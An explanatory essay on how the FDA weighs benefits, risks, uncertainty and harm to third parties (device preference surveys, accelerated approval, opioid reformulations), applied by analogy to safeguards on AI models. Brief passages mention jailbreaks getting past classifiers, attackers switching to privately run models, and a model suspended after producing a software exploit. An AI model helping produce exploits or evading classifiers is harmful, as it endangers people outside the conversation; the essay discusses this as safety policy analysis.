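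The ten-percentage-point goal was somebody's judgment of how much weight loss would be worthwhile, so missing it left open whether patients would accept less. The survey addressed that question, and patients are well placed to answer it. But their answer depends on which weight loss they have in mind. Someone 50 kg above a healthy weight would lose about 12 kg with the implant and about 8 kg with the sham, so only about 4 kg is due to the device. A person who would have surgery to lose 12 kg might not have it to lose an extra 4 kg.

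It is also hard to tell how much difference the survey made. The panel had already found that the benefits outweighed the risks, partly because 18-month data suggested that the weight loss lasted, and the FDA might have approved the implant on that basis alone. Sales would be one check on whether patients wanted the implant as much as the survey implied. According to AccessGUDID's *Model 2502 Maestro Clinician Programmer*, a component that doctors need to adjust the implant is no longer in commercial distribution. That is weak evidence against the survey, since devices also fail because of their price or lack of insurance coverage.

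### The limits on preferences

For devices, the FDA defines an unreasonable risk as one that "no set of reasonable patients would be willing to endure" for the probable benefit. A device passes this test easily, because one group of willing patients is enough, but the FDA can still refuse it because of other evidence. Patients' willingness to take a drug also does not justify approving it if it would do more harm than good overall.

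Within those limits, preferences can change who gets a product. In one of the FDA's hypothetical cases, a knee implant gives disappointing results on average, but patients with the worst pain and stiffness seem to gain more from it, without more side effects. Their expected gain exceeds the minimum that patients in a survey said they would need. The FDA might then approve the implant only for those patients.

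Preferences can also change what counts as a benefit. Another hypothetical device smooths facial wrinkles, but the effect fades, and patients may need repeat procedures with further risks. The FDA's reviewers at first consider this a serious drawback. But many patients surveyed prefer a temporary effect, because a permanent implant might look wrong as they age. The FDA might therefore approve the device with a label explaining that the effect is limited. A clinical trial would not have corrected the reviewers, because their mistake was about what patients wanted.

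Companies were slow to submit patient preference studies. According to *Integrating the Voice of the Patient Into the Medical Device Regulatory Process*, preference information had played a part in only five completed device decisions by 2020, partly because companies were unsure how to design a suitable study and had no standard for choosing a method.

### The latest guidance

In March 2026, the FDA replaced its 2016 guidance on patient preference information for devices. Gebben, writing for the agency in *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information over the Total Product Life Cycle*, explains that the definition of preference information is the same, but the new text covers a product's whole life. A company might use focus groups to find an unmet need, a survey to choose what its trial should measure, and another survey after launch to learn how patients view risks that are still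 unknown. At companies' request, the guidance also includes more examples and an appendix on methods of analysis. Lolli (2026) points out in *FDA Presses Forward On Incorporating Patient Preferences In Device Decision Making* that submitting a study remains voluntary.

For medicines, the main development is the draft E22 guideline, which the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) endorsed for consultation in November 2025. Regulators and drug companies agree on common standards through the ICH. The draft covers only stated preferences, and under it the views of doctors and caregivers are no substitute for those of patients. One suggested use is to find out whether patients would accept a particular safety precaution. The FDA lacked this information for clozapine.

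According to *Designing a Patient Preference Study on Subcutaneous Medical Devices*, the EMA had already endorsed recommendations from PREFER, a European research project on preference studies. Pignatti, who presented the ICH draft for the EMA, stressed that preference studies are optional and do not replace efficacy and safety data. In *European groups weigh in on ICH E22 guideline on patient preference studies*, Eglovitch (2026) reports that European groups questioned how a study from one region could apply in another, and that a major industry group wanted caregivers included.

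### How far to trust the answers

People in a survey don't have to live with their choices. Someone who picks an imaginary operation may still refuse a real one.

The wording of a risk also affects people's choices. In a study that the FDA cites, people imagined that they had lung cancer and chose between treatments such as surgery and radiation. More of them chose surgery when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% death rate, although the two are the same. The FDA recommends giving both versions.

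Small probabilities are probably a bigger problem for anyone interested in rare disasters. The FDA advises researchers to avoid decimals and fractions, use the same denominator throughout, and add pictures, such as a grid of 100 figures with two shaded to show a 2% risk. But a grid of 100 can't show a risk of one in 10,000, and the maximum acceptable risk in the natalizumab survey was only 0.38% a year. If participants treat 0.1% and 0.4% alike as "tiny", they will appear hardly to mind a fourfold increase in risk. The estimated weight on risk will then be too low, and the estimated maximum acceptable risk too high.

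A company that pays for a study of its own product can also influence the result without falsifying anything. It can leave out an awkward side effect, or recruit through a patient group whose members are desperate for a new treatment. The FDA's E22 draft asks researchers to justify how they recruit and to set their analysis plan in advance, and suggests registering the plan publicly. They should also check for people who rush through the questions or choose an option that is worse in every respect, and for AI-generated fake participants. If they remove any answers, they should report the results with and without them. These steps make manipulation easier to spot, though a reader still has to notice which attributes are missing. Company influence was less of a concern in the weight-loss survey because the regulator sponsored it.

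### A preference study for AI users

AI developers already collect something like patient-reported outcomes when they ask users to rate an answer, but a rating doesn't show what a user would give up for a better answer. Researchers could measure that with the same kind of experiment, using the safeguards on a model like Claude Fable 5 as the attributes.

They would first interview users in several fields, since a safeguard that a novelist never notices may stop a virologist's work. From the interviews, they would choose a few realistic tasks for each group, such as designing a protein, debugging a server or checking a drug interaction. A drug researcher might then see this choice:

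| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Protein-design requests that go to a weaker fallback model | 5% | 40% |
| Wait for approval before first use | 8 weeks | None |
| How long the developer stores conversations | 30 days | Not stored |
| Monthly price | $150 | $100 |

Each question should also let participants choose neither service, because real users can go to another company. The levels should cover the range that users face, from almost no fallbacks to fallbacks on nearly all requests in a field. Before they start, participants should see unlabelled answers from both models to tasks in their own field. Otherwise they would have to guess how much worse the fallback is, and a user who has only seen the weaker answer may not know what is missing.

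The fitted model would put a dollar value on each inconvenience. Suppose a rise of 10 percentage points in fallbacks lowers a service's value to drug researchers by 0.5, and each additional $10 a month in price lowers it by 0.1. Avoiding the rise is then worth $50 a month to a researcher. If the researcher sends 200 such requests a month, the rise affects 20 of them, so avoiding each fallback is worth $2.50. For students doing coursework, the figure might be five cents. A survey could therefore estimate the average value lost per affected request, which counts of flagged requests don't measure.

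Prices favour people with money, because a student at a poor university might need the stronger model as much as a drug company does and still be unable to offer $50. Researchers could reduce this problem by also measuring the loss in time, such as the number of weeks users would wait for full access. Neither measure includes the patients who would benefit if a user discovered a medicine sooner, so the survey would probably understate the loss from blocking medical research.

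A study of users' preferences could also overstate the loss. Users who expect the results to loosen a safeguard have a reason to exaggerate how much they mind it. Patients may exaggerate too, but they have a reason to be careful, because they might receive a dangerous implant that their answers helped get approved. Developers can check users' answers against their behaviour, including who cancels after a block, who switches models, and who takes the trouble to apply for verified access. Developers also have commercial reasons to want a particular result, so an independent body or a regulator would be a better sponsor for the study.

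The survey should ask users only about their own losses and risks. If it asked biologists what increase in the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic they would accept in return for full access, the model's fitted weights would give a maximum acceptable risk. However, participants in the weight-loss survey were judging a danger to themselves, while nearly everyone a pandemic might kill would be outside the biologists' sample. The result would measure the biologists' willingness to endanger other people, and it could not replace those people's permission.

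## How do regulators decide when benefits and risks are uncertain?

People who take a preference survey see an exact figure for each risk, but regulators rarely have figures that precise for a real product. They usually have to decide from a few trials, before anyone has used the product for very long.

### Why trials miss things

The FDA's guidance on drugs lists several sources of uncertainty, including sampling error. A trial includes only a small share of the patients who will eventually take a drug, so its results would differ somewhat with different patients. Recruiting more patients reduces this error, but it doesn't fix a badly designed trial. If a company measures tumour size when patients care about survival, even a huge trial can leave it unclear whether the drug helps them live longer. Uncertainty can also arise during a trial when patients miss doses or drop out, and those who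 drop out may be the ones the drug has harmed.

According to the FDA, some uncertainty is inevitable when a drug is approved, including how often rare serious side effects occur and whether the drug keeps working over the long term. Once the drug is on sale, doctors may also prescribe it alongside medicines that nobody tested it with, and ordinary clinics may struggle to carry out precautions that worked in a trial.

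Rare harms are especially easy to miss. Suppose 3,000 patients take a new drug in trials and none of them develops liver failure. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, each patient would have a 99.9% chance of escaping it, and the chance that all 3,000 would escape is:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Trials of this size would therefore have about a 1 in 20 chance of missing a harm that affects 1 in 1,000 patients. The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, puts the true rate at no more than about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence, when no case appears among n patients. If a million people then took this drug, up to about 1,000 could develop liver failure, even though the trials recorded no cases.

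Natalizumab's trials included about 3,000 patients and found three cases of the brain infection PML. If the true rate was 1 in 1,000, trials of that size had a 5% chance of finding none. To show with 95% confidence that a side effect occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 patients, a company would need about 30,000 patients without a single case.

PML at least stood out because it is so rare. A drug that raised the rate of heart attacks from 10 to 11 per 1,000 patients would do as much damage as one that caused a new disease in 1 of every 1,000. But a trial with 1,500 patients per group would have about 15 heart attacks in one group and 16 or 17 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

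### When the FDA accepts more uncertainty

The FDA accepts more uncertainty if a disease is serious and has no good treatment, and much less if it is mild and patients have other options. For rare diseases, it may accept smaller trials because there are too few patients for large ones, though the company must still provide substantial evidence that the drug works. Congress went further for devices that treat very rare conditions and allowed the FDA to approve them without the usual proof of effectiveness.

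FDA's *Consideration of Uncertainty in Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approvals* (2019) lists what reviewers consider. They look at how much patients would gain from earlier access, whether a large trial is feasible, and how likely the company is to complete a study after approval. The guidance includes a hypothetical device for a condition that has resisted treatment. The FDA wants to be confident that the device works in more than 70% of patients, and it works in 74% of those in the trial. The number of patients the trial needs depends on how much uncertainty the FDA will accept:

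| Uncertainty accepted | Chance of passing a device that really works in only 70% | Patients needed | Required after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.5% | 535 | Nothing extra |
| Modest | 5% | 385 | A modest study |
| High | 20% | 125 | Extensive data collection, for example through a patient registry |

The FDA says these numbers are only illustrations and expects the highest level of uncertainty to be appropriate only rarely. The calculation also leaves out the opposite mistake, rejecting an effective device. A device that really works in 74% of patients would score below 74%, and so fail, in about half of all trials at any of these sizes.

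When the FDA accepts more uncertainty about a device, it can require a later study, with a deadline, as a condition of approval. It can also require the label to mention the study. It generally plans a public advisory meeting for soon after the results are due, and cancels the meeting if there is nothing to discuss. If the results are poor, it can withdraw the device or, with the company's agreement, restrict its use. The FDA acknowledges that patients have less reason to join a study once they can get the device without it.

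The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI, 2018), an American consumer group, asked the FDA to withdraw the draft of this guidance or limit it to breakthrough devices. It argued that companies would save money on smaller trials and that the later studies would be a poor substitute. The draft did not define a "modest" or "robust" study. CSPI also noted that the FDA had forced only two kinds of device off the market in about half a century, although companies withdraw products themselves more often.

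Its most worrying example was the power morcellator, a tool that cuts up tissue so that surgeons can remove it through a small opening. The tool can spread a hidden cancer, and CSPI says it harmed dozens of women, if not hundreds. Yet nobody sent the FDA a spontaneous report of this for almost 20 years, until one case attracted publicity. Regulators who rely on reports from doctors and patients can mistake a lack of reports for evidence that a device is safe.

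The final guidance kept the 20% example, and recent experience with drugs suggests CSPI was right to worry about later studies. In 2021, the FDA approved Tavneos, a drug for a group of rare autoimmune diseases, although some of its own experts objected that the safety data were too limited. The agency required the manufacturer to run a further safety study of 300 patients. Hilzenrath (2026) reports in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* that only 21 had enrolled by autumn 2025. Meanwhile, the FDA identified dozens of cases in which the drug had possibly or probably caused liver damage, one of the harms the study was supposed to investigate.

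### Approving first and confirming later

Accelerated approval works the same way for drugs that treat serious diseases. The FDA approves a drug based on an early sign that it works, such as shrinking tumours, and the company then runs a larger trial to confirm that patients live longer or better.

In June 2020, the FDA gave accelerated approval to Zepzelca for people whose small cell lung cancer had spread and had grown during or after chemotherapy. It based the decision on how often tumours shrank and how long the effect lasted. The confirmatory trial of 724 participants compared the drug with standard chemotherapy. Half of the patients on Zepzelca alone were still alive after 8.7 months, compared with 10.7 months for chemotherapy (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*). A third group, which took a lower dose with another drug, did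 no better than the chemotherapy group. The FDA withdrew the approval for this use on 30 September 2026.

For more than six years, patients could choose Zepzelca even though it apparently gave them no more time than chemotherapy and may have given them less. Fewer patients had severe side effects on Zepzelca alone (35%) than on chemotherapy (64.4%). Some patients might have preferred it for that reason, but the FDA had not approved it on that basis.

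The manufacturer had agreed to the withdrawal, but a company that resists can delay one for years, as happened with Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2011 and proposed withdrawing it in 2020, after a follow-up trial found no benefit. The Hospitalist reports that the company asked for a hearing, which took place in October 2022, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023. According to Fortune (2023), this was the first time the FDA had formally forced a company to remove a drug with an accelerated approval.

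Regulators don't always accept weaker evidence for drugs that treat deadly diseases. In September 2026, Merck and Daiichi dropped plans to seek accelerated approval for another lung cancer drug after the FDA indicated that the data so far would not support it. Fidler (2026) notes in *Merck, Daiichi end plans to seek speedy approval of lung cancer ADC* that the companies lost their lead over several competitors as a result.

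### Setting the error rate by the cost of each mistake

A regulator facing uncertain evidence can approve a useless or harmful product (a Type I error) or reject one that works (a Type II error). For a trial of a given size, reducing the risk of one error increases the risk of the other.

*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction*, an article on a website critical of the agency, argues that a regulator's mistake corrects itself only when it lets a bad product onto the market. Zepzelca fits this argument because a later trial revealed the problem. But the correction can be very slow. The morcellator caused harm for almost two decades before anyone connected the cases.

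Drug trials conventionally limit the chance of approving a useless drug to 2.5%, whatever the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, argue that this limit should depend on how much damage each mistake would do. They use Bayesian decision analysis, which combines the probability of each outcome with its cost and then looks for the decision with the lowest expected cost. Here "cost" means harm to patients' health rather than money. In simplified form:

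Expected cost = P(useless) × α × C₁ + P(works) × β × C₂ + cost of the trial

P(useless) and P(works) are the chances, estimated before the trial, that the drug is useless or works. α is the chance that a useless drug passes the trial, and C₁ is the harm its side effects would then cause. β is the chance that a working drug fails, and C₂ is the harm to patients who never receive it. The last term covers patients who take a useless drug during the trial and everyone who waits for a working one while the trial runs.

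A stricter pass mark lowers α but raises β. The best pass mark is the point at which making it slightly stricter would add as much expected harm from one mistake as it removed from the other. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in an earlier version of the paper, show that for a trial of a given size this gives:

α = Φ(ln(r) ÷ d − d ÷ 2), where r = (P(works) × C₂) ÷ (P(useless) × C₁)

The ratio r compares the expected harm of rejecting the drug with that of approving it. d measures how clearly the trial can separate a working drug from a useless one, and grows with the number of patients. Φ converts the result into a probability, using the standard bell curve. If the two expected harms are equal, r is 1, its logarithm is zero, and the pass mark falls halfway between the results expected from a useless drug and from a working one. The more harm rejecting a good drug would do, the lower the pass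 mark.

To estimate the costs, Montazerhodjat and Lo used American data on death and disability to score each disease from 0 to 1. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. They scored the side effects of medical treatment at 0.07 for every drug, and assumed that each drug had a 50% chance of working. For pancreatic cancer, r is therefore about 10. They then looked for the trial size with the lowest expected cost:

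| | Pancreatic cancer | Prostate cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of rejecting a good drug, relative to approving a useless one | About 10 | About 0.7 |
| Patients in each half of the trial | 1,027 | 2,414 |
| Chance that a useless drug passes (α) | 27.9% | 1.2% |
| Chance that a working drug passes (1 − β) | 98.8% | 98.2% |

The 2019 version gives an optimal significance threshold of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. On these assumptions, the usual 2.5% threshold is far too strict for the deadlier disease and somewhat too lax for the milder one.

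The direction of this result is convincing, but the percentages depend heavily on the inputs. If the chance that a pancreatic cancer drug works is 60% rather than 50%, the best value of α rises from 27.9% to 51.2%, so a useless drug would be more likely to pass than to fail. The score for prostate cancer is an average over many slow-growing tumours and some lethal ones, and a man with a lethal tumour would presumably want the looser standard. The proposed trial for pancreatic cancer would need about 2,050 people, or 9% of the Americans counted in the data as having the disease.

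The FDA has since drafted guidance on using Bayesian methods in drug trials. The guidance treats the starting probability as information from before the study rather than as a personal belief, an approach that *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) supports. This approach is easier to apply to a drug with years of earlier research than to something entirely new.

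### Incentives to produce evidence

The calculation assumes a fixed chance that a drug works, but companies choose which drugs to test, and a looser standard could change their choices. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) models companies that know more about their drugs than the FDA does and uses $50 million as a cautious estimate of the cost of the final trials.

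Suppose a company privately believes its drug is useless but would earn $1 billion if the FDA approved it. With a 2.5% chance of passing, the expected revenue is $25 million, so the trials aren't worth running. With a 27.9% chance, it is $279 million, so the company has good reason to run them. Other companies would do the same, and the share of useless drugs in trials would rise well above the 50% that justified the looser standard.

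If approval were worth only $150 million, a useless drug would lose money even with a 27.9% chance of passing. Companies therefore have less incentive to abuse a looser standard when a drug's market is small, and *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) suggests that the FDA might consider one for less lucrative drugs. These models probably exaggerate the incentive to test ineffective drugs somewhat, because they assume that a company earns the full reward even if its drug doesn't work. In practice, doctors may eventually stop prescribing such a drug and insurers may stop paying for it.

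Companies also have little reason to hurry with a study that could lead regulators to withdraw an approval. AI developers would face similar incentives if they could loosen a biology safeguard based on a quick internal test. They would have less reason to pay for a long trial in which outside experts measured how much the model helps a novice.

### Theoretical risks and benefits

The FDA's guidance on devices generally excludes "theoretical" risks and benefits, meaning those that lack valid scientific evidence. The FDA counts controlled studies, well-documented case histories and significant experience with a product on the market as valid evidence, but generally not isolated case reports or unsupported opinions.

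This rule is sensible for an ordinary implant. Without it, a competitor could block a good device by speculating about a disaster, and a manufacturer could excuse real injuries by promising unproven benefits. But read literally, the rule would exclude from an AI assessment both a pandemic that a model helped to start and a model that cured most cancers, because nobody has significant experience of either.

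Leaving out both speculative benefits and speculative risks would favour weaker safeguards, even though it sounds even-handed. Everyday benefits would still count, because millions of people use AI models and researchers can measure how much time they save. Leaving out speculative cures would reduce the apparent loss from a biology safeguard, but leaving out the risk of a pandemic would remove the main reason for having it. The assessment would then show a measurable loss of use and almost no reduction in risk.

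In practice the rule is less rigid, partly because engineering tests count as evidence. The FDA also lets weak evidence raise doubts about a device, even though the same evidence could not show that it is safe. By analogy, a credible report that a model had given dangerous help would be a reason to investigate, but a few months without such a report would not prove the model safe.

Engineering tests work well for implants partly because, as the FDA's uncertainty guidance notes, people generally understand how devices work and fail better than they do for drugs. For an AI-assisted attack, testers can measure whether a model improves a novice's plan or how often a jailbreak gets past a classifier, but not how many people would attempt an attack or whether the resulting pathogen would spread. Estimates of attempts and spread rest largely on expert opinion, so a strict reviewer could still call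 the overall risk theoretical.

Scores on such tests resemble the tumour measurements that regulators relied on to approve Zepzelca, because both stand in for the outcome people care about. A larger trial that counted deaths showed that the tumour measurements were misleading, but nobody can run an equivalent trial for a pandemic.

### Events that happen once

Benefit-risk assessment works well in large part because the same treatment is used many times. If a drug saves 12 lives per 100 patients on average and 10,000 people take it, about 1,200 of them will survive because of it. An average is much less informative about a single event. A 1% chance of a pandemic that kills ten million people works out at 100,000 expected deaths, but that outcome is unlikely because the pandemic will either kill millions or not happen at all.

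The rule of three shows why a clean record is less reassuring for catastrophes than for side effects. If a billion conversations with a model have led to no catastrophes, the true rate could still be as high as three per billion, which would mean about three catastrophes in the next billion conversations. Likewise, a drug that has caused no liver failure in 3,000 patients could still cause about three cases in the next 3,000. A regulator can accept three cases of liver failure if the drug does enough good, and can stop sales once they appear, but even one catastrophe may be too many.

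The evidence is even weaker if we count years instead of conversations. Five years without a catastrophe, treated as five independent trials, would be compatible with a yearly chance of catastrophe as high as 45%. The years also wouldn't be comparable, because developers keep releasing more capable models and attackers keep learning how to use them.

Bayesian decision analysis can in principle handle a single event, since it needs only probabilities and losses, but those numbers would have to come from judgment. Suppose a model's help with medical research would save 50 lives, and releasing it adds a small chance of a pandemic that kills ten million people. If that chance is one in a million, the expected loss is ten lives and release looks worthwhile, but at one in 100,000 the expected loss is 100 lives and release looks like a mistake. No feasible experiment could distinguish between these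 two probabilities.

The formula for α shows the same problem. When a trial provides almost no information, d is close to zero and α approaches either 100% or 0%, depending only on whether r is above or below 1. A regulator following the formula would then approve everything or nothing, based on the beliefs and losses entered at the start.

Approving a product first and studying it later also depends on harm appearing gradually and stopping when the product is withdrawn. Some effects of AI safeguards fit this pattern. A developer could loosen a classifier for a month, count how many false positives disappear and how many minor abuses follow, and tighten it again if necessary. A catastrophe might come without warning. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 in June 2026, but suspending a model after it has helped someone release a pathogen would not stop the pathogen from spreading.

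## What happens when the harm falls on people who are not patients?

Most drug decisions weigh benefits and harms to the same person, who can refuse the drug or stop. The FDA judges a drug by its effect on a whole group, so some patients lose while others gain, but all of them take it hoping to get better. Misuse of an AI model differs because users gain from the model while much of the risk falls on strangers who have no chance to refuse it.

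Medical regulators have faced this problem mainly with opioids, painkillers such as oxycodone and morphine that act on the body much as heroin does. A tablet prescribed for back pain can end up with a teenager in the same house or a buyer on the street. The parallel with AI is only partial, because people who die of an overdose have usually taken the drug themselves, and patients are at risk too. According to the National Academies' *Pain Management and the Opioid Epidemic* (2017), careful studies found addiction in about 8% of people with an opioid prescription for pain. Still, regulators have had to decide how much pain relief patients should lose to make other people safer.

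### Counting harm beyond the patient

Annual deaths from prescription opioids in the United States tripled between 1999 and 2011, while the FDA generally reviewed these drugs the same way as any other. In 2016, it asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, how to account for harm to society. Their committee proposed that the FDA consider not only the patient's pain and risk of addiction but also household members, crime, unemployment, the black market, and infections spread through shared needles.

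The FDA would list all these outcomes and estimate their size, if necessary from unusual sources such as online forums and people in addiction treatment. It would then convert them, as far as possible, to a common unit such as the quality-adjusted life year, a year of life weighted by the person's health. The National Academies accepted that many of the estimates would be poor, but argued that a regulator should not ignore an important harm just because it is hard to measure.

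The proposal also changes what counts as a good drug. The committee imagined a new opioid that causes 500 overdose deaths a year but prevents 5,000 by displacing more dangerous opioids. Approving it might be excellent policy, but a review of that drug alone would count only the 500 deaths it causes. Conversely, a tablet that is harder to misuse might do little good if the only patients who switched to it would never have become addicted anyway.

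The FDA already had precedents. In 2009, it learned that children were suffering serious side effects after touching skin where a patient had applied testosterone gel. It required a prominent warning and a REMS, the first designed solely to protect someone other than the patient. Patients lost almost nothing, since they could keep using the gel if they followed clearer instructions.

Restricting opioids is harder on patients. In 2008, the FDA opposed stricter legal controls on painkillers containing hydrocodone, partly because some patients might be left in pain. It changed its position in 2013, and the controls took effect the next year. Doctors then prescribed much less hydrocodone, but the National Academies found it was still unclear whether anyone's health had improved. A fall in prescriptions could mean less misuse, more untreated pain or both. Similarly, a count of blocked AI requests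 could include attempts at misuse, legitimate requests or both.

The FDA set out its approach in a draft, *Opioid Analgesic Drugs* (2019). Reviewers start with the benefits and risks to patients who take the drug as directed, and compare the drug with existing painkillers. They then consider misuse, addiction, accidental exposure and overdose among patients and others, such as children and visitors to the home. The FDA also asks companies to report how people misuse similar drugs, and whether a tablet that is hard to snort might lead people to inject it instead.

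The FDA did not adopt a common unit or say how many patients' pain relief would justify one overdose in someone else. In *Comments on the FDA's Draft Guidance for Industry*, the American consumer group Public Citizen called the draft "woefully inadequate" because the FDA listed general factors instead of telling companies what evidence to collect. The framework was still a draft in May 2026, according to the FDA's web page *Opioid Analgesic Drugs* (2026). However, in its final 2023 guidance on drugs in general, the agency confirms that it considers misuse by people other than the patient when it assesses controlled substances.

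In the same guidance, the FDA cites a 2018 statute, the SUPPORT Act, as recognising that the agency may weigh the risk of misuse. The statute does not settle how much weight that risk should get. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The SUPPORT for Patients and Communities Act (P.L. 115-271)*, the relevant section requires the government to hold a public meeting on the obstacles to developing non-addictive treatments for pain and addiction, and then to issue guidance. One of the topics is how the FDA counts misuse.

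### Opana ER

In 2006, the FDA approved Opana ER, which contains the opioid oxymorphone, for pain that needs relief around the clock. In 2012, its manufacturer, Endo, introduced a new tablet meant to be harder to snort or inject. The FDA found that the tablet met its approval standards, but refused to let Endo describe it on the label as a deterrent to abuse, because the data did not show that it would meaningfully reduce abuse.

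After the change, many people who misused the drug switched from snorting it to injecting it, which is more dangerous. FDA (2017) linked the injections to an outbreak of HIV and hepatitis C and to cases of a serious blood disorder. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *FDA requests first opioid removal from market after abuse sparks HIV outbreak* describes the HIV outbreak as the largest in Indiana's history.

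In March 2017, outside advisers voted 18–8 that the drug's benefits no longer outweighed its risks. In June, the FDA asked Endo to withdraw the drug, the first time the agency had tried to remove an opioid painkiller from sale because of the public health consequences of abuse. Endo agreed in July (Brennan 2017, *Endo Pulls Opioid From US Market at FDA's Request*).

The FDA cited no new danger to patients who swallowed the tablets as directed. Those patients lost a treatment because other people misused it, although they could still use other opioids. The case is a clear precedent for counting misuse against a product that works for its intended users. But the FDA did not estimate in its announcement how many people would stop injecting opioids after the withdrawal and how many would inject something else.

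### OxyContin and heroin

Researchers have studied that question in detail for OxyContin, which Purdue Pharma introduced in 1996. *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2018) explains that each tablet contains a large dose of oxycodone, 10 to 80 mg, because it releases the drug over as long as 12 hours. Percocet, another painkiller with the same ingredient, contains 2.5 to 10 mg. People who misused OxyContin crushed the tablet and snorted, smoked or injected the powder, which gave them the whole dose at once.

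On August 5, 2010, Purdue stopped shipping the original OxyContin tablet without public notice, and four days later began shipping a new one. The new tablet turns gummy instead of powdery when crushed, which makes it much harder to snort or inject. It was the first drug the FDA allowed to be labeled as deterring abuse. The price did not change, and patients who swallowed it as directed presumably lost little.

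The new tablet seems to have worked as Purdue intended. Many studies found that misuse of OxyContin fell. Oxycodone shipments, which had been rising steadily, levelled off and then dipped. But the national death rate from heroin roughly quadrupled over the next four years.

To test whether the new tablet was responsible, Evans and colleagues looked for the date when each trend changed. For every date from the start of 2009 to the end of 2011, they fitted one curve to the data before it and another to the data after it. The best-fitting date was August 2010 for oxycodone prescriptions and September 2010 for heroin deaths. None of seven other opioids showed a significant downward turn in that quarter, so a general change in doctors' habits is an unlikely explanation.

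If the tablet was to blame, heroin deaths should have risen most where oxycodone was widely used and heroin was easy to buy. To test this, Evans and colleagues divided the states into four groups by their oxycodone shipments and heroin death rates in 2008 and 2009. Heroin deaths rose faster in every group after the change, and the increase was largest in states that had been high on both measures. Heroin had been killing 0.083 people per 100,000 each month in those states, and the added growth was enough to double that rate in about a year and a half.

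Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, reached a similar result with annual data. They found that heroin deaths rose much more in states where OxyContin misuse had been most common before the change. In an early version of the study, they attributed "as much as 80 percent" of the shift to the new tablet, according to Bangor Daily News' *How an abuse deterrent drug created the heroin epidemic* (2017).

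Surveys suggest how this could have happened. Among 244 people who entered treatment for OxyContin abuse after the change, about a third said they had switched to other drugs, and about 70% of those, or nearly a quarter of the whole group, had switched to heroin. In the general population, fewer than 1% of people who had recently used painkillers recreationally had ever tried heroin, while 79% of recent heroin users had started with painkillers. Far more people misused painkillers than used heroin, so the heroin market could grow greatly even if only a small share of them switched.

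The new tablet was one of several changes around 2010. Florida tightened its rules on "pill mills", clinics that prescribed opioids recklessly, and other states began to monitor prescriptions. Mexican suppliers were bringing cheap, pure heroin to suburbs and small towns. The National Academies were more cautious than either group of economists, and concluded only that heroin's falling price, together with efforts to curb prescription misuse, may have contributed to the rise in heroin use.

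Evans and colleagues found that none of these explanations fitted the sudden turn in 2010. The price of heroin fell only slightly between 2010 and 2012, so each 1% fall would have had to increase demand by more than 15% to account for the deaths. Death records are also incomplete, since 20–25% of drug poisoning deaths are recorded without the name of a drug. When Evans and colleagues adjusted for this, the estimated increase in heroin deaths became larger.

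The evidence that the new tablet increased heroin deaths is therefore strong, but its effect on total deaths is less certain. Evans and colleagues could not rule out that, for the country as a whole, a heroin death replaced each opioid death that the tablet prevented. They state this as a finding in their summary, but failing to rule it out doesn't prove it happened. After the change, deaths from heroin and other opioids combined grew more slowly in three of the four groups of states, and slightly faster in the fourth, where both oxycodone and heroin had been common.

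Alpert and colleagues also found less evidence of a fall in total opioid deaths, and suggested that some people had moved to other opioids, including fentanyl, which is more dangerous. The long-run effect could be better or worse than the early figures, because a tablet that is hard to crush may stop some people from ever starting to misuse opioids, but a larger illegal market can go on to sell stronger drugs.

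### Where do blocked users go?

A safeguard on an AI model may also send people elsewhere. The risk it removes depends on what they can do with their next best option:

Risk removed = risk if attackers use this model − risk if they use the alternative

Suppose a classifier blocks 100 people who want to build a weapon. Forty give up, and 60 switch to another model that gives them half as much help. The block has removed 70% of the help they would have received. If the other model is just as helpful, the block has removed only 40%. A developer that counts blocked requests would report the same success in both cases.

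Blocking requests could even increase the risk, as the new Opana tablet did. If an attacker moves to a model that anyone can download and run privately, the developer can no longer see the attacker's requests. If the attacker had stayed, the developer might have noticed a pattern in the requests and alerted the authorities. Routing suspicious requests to a weaker model has the same problem if the attacker sees a notice of the change and leaves.

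Substitution is less of a worry for biological weapons than for opioids. People with an addiction have a powerful reason to find a replacement, and heroin was a cheap and close one. If only one or two models can give expert help with a pathogen, an attacker who is blocked has no close substitute, at least until other developers catch up. The state comparison is consistent with this reasoning, since growth in combined deaths slowed except in states where heroin and oxycodone had both been common. By contrast, blocking the software exploit that led to Fable 5's suspension would have stopped very few attackers, because eight other models could also produce it.

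A good alternative also limits what legitimate users lose, so developers need to know where both legitimate users and attackers go when they are blocked. Developers could test rival models on the tasks their own safeguards block, and interview customers who cancel. To track attackers, they could monitor online forums and work with the police, much as the FDA expects opioid companies to use forums and law enforcement data.

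### Can users' gains outweigh strangers' risks?

Other medicines besides opioids also affect people who don't take them. A vaccine can protect unvaccinated people, and the FDA considers the spread of disease when it reviews a vaccine. Antibiotics can harm other people because their use encourages resistant bacteria. Since 2003, American antibiotic labels have included an instruction for doctors to prescribe the drugs only when they strongly suspect a bacterial infection.

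Regulators who count such effects still have to decide whether a benefit to one person can make up for a risk to another. One view is that they should add up all the benefits and harms, whoever receives them. On this view, a person saved by a new medicine matters as much as a person killed by a pathogen. The National Academies' hypothetical opioid fits this view, because the 500 people it kills need not be among the 5,000 who would otherwise have died.

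People who favour adding up harms and benefits across everyone can also point out that ordinary life would be impossible if every risk to others needed their consent. An ambulance rushing to a heart attack endangers pedestrians who have no connection to the patient. Few people would ban ambulances for that reason, and most pedestrians are safer in a city that has them.

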